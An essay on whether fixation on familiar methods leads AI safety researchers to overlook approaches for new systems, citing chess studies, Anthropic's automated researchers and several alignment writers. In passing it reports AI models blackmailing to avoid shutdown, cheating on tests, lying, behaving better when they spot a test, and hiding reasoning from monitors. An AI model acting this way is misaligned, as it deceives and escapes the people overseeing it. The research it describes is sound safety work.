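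Chen and colleagues also tried to make the agents' ideas less conventional. In two extra runs, they accepted a method only if a language model judged it novel enough. The winning method's novelty score rose from 39 to 64 on sycophancy and from 42 to 66 on power seeking. The human ideas had scored 36 and 41, so without this rule the agents were about as conventional as the people. The novel methods did at least as well on the tests the agents were optimising. In a separate test, where an AI system simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the novel method did much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy. The power-seeking result suggests that the agents had been missing a better method, but it comes from a single run.

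Human ideas didn't usefully broaden the agents' search. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others, and the two sets did about equally well. The two starting points may not have been very different, though, because the agents could abandon the human idea after giving it a fair try, and all of them had read the same literature survey.

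Scores on agreed tests made it possible to see which ideas were better. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider research without such scores, where people have to judge whether an argument or result is convincing. They argue that automating this research could produce systematic errors that neither the people nor the agents notice, leaving everyone confident in a wrong conclusion. This is an argument, not an experimental finding, but it points to a risk in relying on an assistant for a second opinion. A researcher who asks an assistant to check for alternatives and hears that there are none will be more confident than before, even if both have missed the same alternative.

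## Do the findings predict that experienced safety researchers will overlook approaches suited to new AI systems?

Neither Luchins nor the chess researchers studied people who work on AI. Anyone who wants to forecast what safety researchers will miss has to combine several claims, any of which could be false:

1. A new kind of AI system looks familiar to the researchers who study it.
2. A familiar method comes to mind first.
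3. That method gives a passable result, with no sign of failure.
4. A better approach is within the researchers' reach.
5. Experience makes them more likely to miss it.

The first four claims together predict that some researchers will miss a better approach, but only the fifth, about experience, predicts that experienced researchers will miss it more often than newcomers. The forecast depends on all five claims, so it is less certain than any one of them. If each had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, all five would be true about a third of the time.

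### Does a new system look familiar?

People usually interact with a language model by typing text and reading its replies, so a model trained in a new way can look just like the previous one to its users. The bridge experts had trouble with this kind of change, when they had to play by new rules with the same cards.

Even companies hopeful about current methods accept that a dangerous change might not be visible. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) sets out three scenarios, from one where existing techniques are nearly enough to one where safety is essentially unsolvable. It warns that the worst scenarios might look like the best ones until very powerful systems exist.

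The chess players had to work out from the board alone that a position was unusual, while safety researchers often know how a model was built, and some helped to train it. Strong chess players were also good at noticing small differences between positions. The prediction is therefore more plausible for outside researchers, who may see only a model's answers, and for changes that build up gradually over several versions.

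### Does a familiar method come to mind first?

The chess experiments are good evidence that experienced safety researchers will overlook approaches suited to new AI systems, because most players saw the familiar move first. Something similar seems to happen in safety research. Anthropic's automated researchers mostly chose the standard technique for two of the behaviours they worked on, although they were AI agents, not people.

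Starting with the usual method is often sensible. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, gives an example in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). (Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers intend.) In tests, several companies' models had been willing to blackmail people to avoid being shut down. Anthropic responded with more training by ordinary means, using examples of good behaviour, new practice scenarios and extra data for the model that scores answers. Leike reports that the behaviour fell to essentially zero from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards.

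### Does it give a passable result with no sign of failure?

In chess, the familiar move kept players from finding a better one when it was good, but rarely when it was a blunder. The nine experts who found the better move in Sheridan and Reingold's experiment said afterwards that they had tested the familiar idea first, ruled out a checkmate in that corner, and then considered moves elsewhere.

Safety researchers can ask the same question through automated auditing, which Leike describes as having one AI model invent a situation that might tempt the tested model to misbehave, and another judge what it did. He calls this the best measure available, though very imperfect. One weakness is that a model may recognise a test and behave better because of it. While developing Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic found that a set of training data was making this problem worse and removed it. The finished model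 recognised tests less often and behaved better.

Many failures are obvious anyway. Leike lists some from models of late 2024 and 2025, including one that cheated on programming tests and another that often lied. He was worried enough to write an internal memo about them, which he now thinks was too gloomy. Anyone who read those results could see that the existing methods were not enough.

The answer may change as models become more capable. Evan Hubinger, who leads an Anthropic team that looks for weaknesses in the company's safety methods, argues in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that researchers have so far met only the easy version of the problem, because people can still read what a model did and judge whether it was wrong. Models caught misbehaving have mostly written down their bad reasons, and he expects later ones to hide them better. Leike agrees that current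 work is on "easy mode". Once people cannot follow what a model is doing, he writes, improving it would be like raising a score on a test "that you can't look at and don't fully trust".

A researcher who gets a high score on such a test would be like a chess player who has found the smothered mate, because both have an answer that looks like success. So the claim seems false for much of today's work but could become true for the systems the forecast is about. Even then, researchers would have more than one chance to find a better approach, like the students who had fifty water-jar puzzles in which to find the short method.

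### Is a better approach within reach?

The Einstellung effect occurs only when a person misses a better solution they could have found, and nobody can write an extinction problem for a method that does not exist yet.

Some of the field's critics say the best approach is far from ready. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about advanced AI, reviewed about a dozen proposals in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022). He liked the work of a few theorists who were trying to understand what minds and goals are, but he expected that, at the previous decade's pace, such work would take a century to produce enough understanding to align a powerful system. Researchers who don't use an approach that is so far from ready do not have a blind spot about it.

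Researchers can also fail to solve a problem they are working on directly. Leike writes that his colleagues spent much of 2025 looking for ways for people to supervise AI systems on tasks with no clear right answer. They made little progress and don't really know why. A familiar solution may have kept them from seeing a better one, but the problem may simply be hard.

Some researchers are probably missing small improvements within reach, such as a cheaper test or a different choice of training data. The experiments give good reason to expect misses like these, but much less reason to expect that the field is overlooking an entire theory because its members keep thinking of something else.

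### Does experience make missing it more likely?

This claim has the weakest evidence. In chess, the more skilled players missed fewer of the better moves. Experts and novices did equally badly in one of Sheridan and Reingold's positions, but even that result doesn't suggest that experience is harmful.

The studies of accountants and baseball fans support the claim, and so do the water-jar experiments, in which students with more practice found the long method harder to give up. But those students had practised one method, and a safety researcher's experience usually includes several methods and many failures.

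Safety researchers may also not have had time to become very entrenched. The 28 who supplied ideas for Anthropic's comparison averaged only 2.5 years of technical AI safety work. Many had probably worked on machine learning for longer and could have brought habits from it. Even so, the difference between two and six years of experience is quite unlike the difference between an average club chess player and a Grandmaster.

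### A new position or a new game

Whether experience helps or hurts probably depends on how different the new system is from earlier ones. If it is like an unfamiliar position in the same game, the chess results apply, and the most experienced researchers should be the least likely to miss a better approach. If it is more like what Bilalić and colleagues call a new game, the studies of bridge players and accountants apply, and experience could be a handicap.

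Here is an invented example of an unfamiliar position. A company's new language model is larger than the last one and has started to flatter people during long conversations. The usual remedy, more training on examples of honest replies, halves the problem. A better remedy is to find and remove the batch of training data that taught the model to flatter. A researcher who has worked on six generations of models and one who has worked on a single generation both think of more training first, then each spend an afternoon looking for something better. The veteran remembers once tracing a quite different fault to a bad batch of data, while the newcomer has read about such cases but doesn't think of them.

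In an invented example, a company releases a new kind of AI system that keeps learning from each customer, so that after a month no two copies are alike. A veteran safety researcher has tested forty models before release, and her tests have always predicted fairly well how the models would behave afterwards. She runs the same tests on this system, and when it passes, she approves it. A newcomer, who has no such record to rely on, asks what the system will be like in six weeks and suggests testing some customers' copies every Friday. The veteran could have quickly thought of this herself if someone had told her that she couldn't test before release.

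In the second example, the veteran is still the better researcher in most ways. Once the weekly tests begin, she will write better ones, because she knows how models can pass a test without having learned what it was meant to check. Like the bridge experts, she has lost only part of her advantage. But if the company never begins weekly testing, she will have little chance to use this knowledge.

The two examples are extremes, and a real system could combine them. It might answer questions as its predecessor did and need the same tests for most faults, but also have a memory that those tests don't cover. Chess also has an intermediate case, in players who lose some of their skill outside their specialist opening.

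Researchers could prepare more easily if they knew which case they were facing. But the veteran in the second example has no obvious reason to think the problem is a new kind, because the system passed all her tests.

### The critics' case

In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, compares the field to a drunk man who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there. He believes that most safety researchers work on problems because they are easy, and that solving those problems is unlikely to decide whether people survive powerful AI.

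His main explanation is selection. He imagines two new researchers, Alice and Bob. Alice spends a few months on how to get an AI system to reveal what it knows, even when it could fool the instruments people use to check. She learns that the problem is very hard, sees that she is making no progress and moves to policy work. Bob spends the same months on debate, a proposal in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge the answer. He produces some small results, feels that he is making progress and gets more funding. When this happens to hundreds of people, the field fills with researchers like Bob, because funders can easily see that he has produced results but not whether they matter.

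Wentworth thinks companies select ideas in a similar way. A chief executive who wants to build powerful AI quickly has a reason to adopt a safety theory that permits it, and may sincerely believe that theory.

He also describes "flinching away". A third imaginary researcher, Carol, realises that a system might hide its failures by tampering with the sensors people rely on. She briefly wonders whether anyone could solve the problem without trusting the sensors at all. She can't see where to start, so within seconds she returns to an easier question, and afterwards she finds a reason why it is useful.

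Wentworth says he assumes the streetlight claim in his post and does not try to prove it. He also accepts that, under his selection model, the easy problems could be the right ones. Some readers found the post insightful, while others thought it unfair. One reviewer wrote that much of what he calls streetlighting is a sensible preference for problems that people can make progress on.

Soares thinks current methods might not carry over because he expects a "sharp left turn", a point at which a system's abilities suddenly spread to many new kinds of task but whatever made it well behaved does not spread with them. He imagines a scientist who scans animals' brains throughout evolution and gradually learns to tell from the visual system what an animal sees. Then one species of primate invents language and starts to think about abstract mathematics, and the scans reveal very little about those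 thoughts. On this view, the tools researchers develop on today's models could improve every year and then suddenly stop working.

Soares's argument makes it plausible that new AI systems will need different methods, and it explains why researchers might get little warning. He says his theory does not predict that people will get much more evidence in advance than they already have. That makes the theory hard to test, because a decade of good results with existing methods would fit it almost as well as a decade of bad ones.

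He complains that most researchers avoid the central problem. He says some study a local feature of modern systems and call it alignment, while others pursue plans that assume away the hard part. He admits that the researchers he criticises would probably not endorse his descriptions, since he wrote most of the dialogues himself and checked only a few with the people concerned. He is also pleasantly surprised by how many proposals have some bearing on the hard problem, though he thinks few people are working on them. He would feel better about a hundred unrelated lines of research, even if he doubted each one.

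Wentworth and Soares both describe a field that might miss what it needs, but neither blames long experience. Wentworth worries about newcomers and the student clubs that recruit them, and Soares complains about most newcomers. Wentworth wants recruits with roughly the skills of a physicist a few years past a doctorate, and he thinks nothing can replace years of technical study. This is close to the chess researchers' advice to gain more expertise, except that he wants expertise from outside machine learning.

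### The case for learning from current models

Anthropic argues that researchers can't work out AI safety by reasoning alone, because there are too many possible systems, ways to fail and remedies. People who reason without experiments are likely to become attached to problems that never arise and to miss large ones that do. Theorists might therefore be prone to fixation too, since someone who has thought about one imagined catastrophe for fifteen years has a familiar idea that might direct what they notice.

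In the same statement, Anthropic says it would be wrong to assume that the methods that worked on present problems will solve all future ones, and that some problems may appear only when a system is clever enough to deceive people. It therefore argues for studying the most capable models available, because larger models differ in kind from smaller ones and some safety methods work only on large models. It also says it is not very attached to its own plans and spreads its research over several approaches.

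A company that sells AI models has a commercial interest in believing that safety research requires building them. That interest doesn't make the argument wrong, but it fits Wentworth's story about convenient theories. A company's statement that it is willing to change its plans is also weak evidence that its researchers are, since the strong chess players were confident about their peers too and were mistaken.

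More recent defenders make a better case because they say which parts of the problem remain untouched. Hubinger describes three ways training might produce a model with bad goals, and gives his early 2024 estimate of the chance that each would be catastrophic. He has since lowered his estimate for one of these, that a model becomes misaligned simply by learning to predict text, from 5–10% to 1–5%, because larger models have not become misaligned this way. His highest estimate, 20–25%, was for training models to achieve results in the world over long periods, as running a business would require. He argues that such training rewards gathering money and influence. In late 2025 he thought companies had barely started training models this way.

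Hubinger proposes recreating new problems on a small scale before they arise. Researchers deliberately train a model to have a known fault, then check whether their methods can find and remove it. They call such models "model organisms", which Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* explains as a reference to the fruit flies that biologists study. He thinks researchers could now make model organisms with long-term goals, before such goals appear in ordinary products.

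Testing methods on model organisms, which are models with deliberately built faults, addresses the danger that a method gives passable results with no sign of failure. When researchers know that a model has a fault, a method that reports nothing wrong has plainly failed, as a blunder does in chess. But researchers can only build faults they have thought of, so these tests could still not reveal that a method misses an important fault nobody has imagined.

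Hubinger is also enthusiastic about interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. He argues that a more capable model may get better at looking well behaved, but it isn't obvious that it will get better at not thinking about misbehaving. Soares also supports this work, but he doubts it will go far enough to make sense of a mind that has changed as much as he expects, so they mostly disagree about what happens after the change.

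Leike thinks people can avoid this problem by building an AI researcher about as good as a person and trusting it to work out how to align far more capable systems. Experts could still check its work because they would understand it. He also expects today's models to develop into such a researcher by small steps, so the people involved would not face a sudden change.

The answer depends on whether expert review would catch the important mistakes. One reader replied to Leike that science corrects itself because different groups make different errors, while many copies of one model would tend to make the same ones. Leike expects that automated research could speed up progress so much that little time remains to solve the harder problem. If the change is continuous but takes only weeks, experienced researchers may have almost as little time to adapt as if it were sudden.

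### Has anyone applied the Einstellung effect to safety researchers?

Apparently nobody has published a study that tests safety researchers for the Einstellung effect, or a detailed argument that applies the chess and water-jar experiments to them specifically. The critics reach similar conclusions but describe different mechanisms.

Wentworth's Carol sees the hard problem and turns away from it, whereas the Candidate Masters wanted the shorter mate but didn't see it. A Candidate Master would presumably find the mate if someone pointed to the crucial squares. Carol already knows where the problem is, so she needs a way to begin, and perhaps a reason to stay with a question that may give her nothing to publish for two years.

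Selection can happen without anyone having a blind spot, as when Alice left despite understanding her problem well. If funding and jobs mostly go to people with quick results, the whole field could neglect an approach that many of its former members had considered. Longer grants might help, but training people to resist their first idea would do little.

The three explanations can all be true at once. Selection determines who stays in the field, and those who stay might then practise the favoured methods until these always come to mind first. A survey finding that researchers work mainly on tractable problems would fit all three explanations, so it would not be evidence for the Einstellung effect in particular.

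### Dropping a favourite method

In 2025, a group of experienced interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind publicly moved away from sparse autoencoders, a method they had invested in heavily.

A language model's internal state at any moment is a long list of numbers, and individual numbers usually have no clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a simpler network that learns to rewrite the list as a combination of a few items from a very large dictionary. Researchers hoped that each item would stand for something a person could name, such as a city or a programming error. From 2023 on, many teams adopted the method, and the DeepMind team released a large public collection of these networks in 2024.

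In March 2025 the team reported a more practical test: detecting harmful intent in what users typed, including requests unlike the examples used to build the detector. Detectors based on sparse autoencoders did worse than a linear probe, which learns a weight for each number in the list and adds up the weighted numbers. The team said it would give basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority but still use them as one tool among others.

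The decision is evidence against strong fixation. The people who made it were among the most practiced in the method, yet they compared it with a simple alternative, published an embarrassing result and changed direction. Someone fixated on a method by the Einstellung effect has no reason to run such a comparison.

But the field also appears to have missed a short method in this case. Linear probes were older, took less compute and were well known to everyone involved, yet many people worked on sparse autoencoders for more than a year before this test. If the field had compared the two earlier, some of those people might have worked on something else.

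The probe can't fully replace the sparse autoencoder, however, because someone has to give it examples of what to look for. A sparse autoencoder is supposed to reveal things in a model that nobody thought to search for, so a researcher with that aim could reasonably choose it even if they knew the probe well. Fashion may also explain the popularity of sparse autoencoders as well as fixation does. The case doesn't separate veterans from newcomers, and the models involved were ordinary language models, so it provides little evidence about how researchers respond to a new kind of system.

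It does support the importance of feedback. A sparse autoencoder produces a dictionary of interesting items whether or not they are useful, so researchers could keep improving their autoencoders and feel that they were succeeding. They had a clear reason to reconsider only when they used one for a task that another method could also do.

### Reading models' written reasoning

The arrival of reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out long reasoning before they answer, is a better test of how the field responds to change. OpenAI released the first widely used one, o1, in September 2024. The written reasoning gave safety researchers something new to examine, since it may include a plan to cheat at a task.

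Safety researchers quickly took up the idea of monitoring a model's reasoning. OpenAI suggested it when it released o1. About six months later, its researchers published a study in which a second model read a reasoning model's reasoning and flagged cheating on programming tasks. In July 2025, researchers from several competing companies and institutes jointly asked developers to preserve this way of checking models, which they called new and fragile.

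The new approach suited the new system, it appeared within months, and established safety researchers were among its main supporters, so the field does not seem stuck on old methods. If experience generally blocked such approaches, we would expect outsiders to have found this one and experienced researchers to have ignored it.

Still, the approach was easy to notice. Before reasoning models existed, some researchers were already studying whether a model's written reasoning matched the real causes of its answers. Reading text is also an obvious thing to do with a language model. A critic such as Wentworth could say that the new systems had given researchers another easy place to look. Researchers adopted this convenient method quickly, but that doesn't show they would find a less convenient one.

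The method's passable results could have made experienced researchers complacent, but at least some of them resisted this. In late 2025, Hubinger wrote that a model's written reasoning might reveal its intentions in some cases, but could do so in general only by an accident of training. He preferred to train models directly to report their intentions honestly. His colleagues at Anthropic and researchers elsewhere had raised similar doubts.

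In September 2026 OpenAI reported that reading the written reasoning had become less reliable for its new model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had done much to establish the method and had evidently kept checking whether it worked. Its report gave other researchers a sign that a familiar method was failing, which the chess players did not have.

It is too early to judge how researchers have responded. A month is long enough to write comments and start experiments, but not to replace a method that many teams depend on. Continuing to read the reasoning would not by itself be a sign of fixation, because a less reliable check can still be useful alongside others. It would be better evidence of fixation if researchers still relied mainly on this check when alternatives they already knew gave better results. Even a clear failure may not make people switch methods, as it didn't for most of Luchins's practised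 volunteers.

We can discuss both cases only because somebody thought of the approaches. An approach that every researcher overlooked leaves no paper, rejected proposal or abandoned project. Researchers can recognise the oversight only later, if someone finds the approach and others realise they could have used it years before.

Even then, researchers may discover an approach late without having overlooked it. Hubinger mentions inoculation prompting, in which researchers tell a model during training that a certain kind of cheating is acceptable there. This makes the model less likely to behave badly elsewhere. Although the method needs little more than an extra sentence, researchers had only recently learned that cheating in training could lead to wider misbehaviour, and few people look for a remedy before they know about the problem.

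### Fast releases, one family of designs

Dane thought that experts stay flexible when their field keeps changing and when they give some attention to things outside it. AI research seems to meet the first condition. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Sonnet 4.5 in September and Opus 4.5 in November, and Leike reports clear differences in how well they behaved. A safety researcher's knowledge of a particular model may be out of date within a year, so habits tied to that model have little time to become fixed.

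Yet most of these models are large language models. Their training has shifted towards reinforcement learning, which Leike says became much more important after 2022. Even so, a researcher could use many of the same tests and remedies on each version.

The field may therefore resemble chess, with new positions but fixed rules. If so, Dane's theory suggests that researchers will remain flexible about anything that changes from one model to the next, such as which faults to expect or how long a model can work alone. Their schemas could still be very stable about what all the models have in common. For example, they might assume that training ends before release, or that they can learn most of what they need to know about a model from its behaviour in a conversation.

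Some researchers are trying to prepare for a larger change. *The Checklist*, a plan written from Anthropic's point of view, says that safety work depends on access to the most advanced technology, and that a company could lose this access by missing a major shift in how people build AI. That concern is mainly about whether a company keeps up with the technology. Even if it does, its safety team can still test the newest kind of system with methods designed for older ones.

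It is harder to say whether safety researchers meet Dane's condition about outside attention. Wentworth wants physicists to join the field, but the physicists he has in mind would bring their own habits. Anthropic's portfolio covers several approaches, though any one researcher may spend every day on a single method. Dane's theory is about individual attention, so variety across a company might not make anyone's schemas more flexible.

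Researchers' daily work is also changing in ways that Dane could not have considered in 2010. Leike writes that Claude now produces almost all of his team's research code and reads most of the transcripts, the records of what models said and did. This could give researchers more time to think about unfamiliar problems and read outside their speciality. It could also mean that they see fewer strange outputs for themselves. A researcher who once noticed an odd sentence in a transcript may now read a summary instead, which is likely to cover what someone already thought to ask for.
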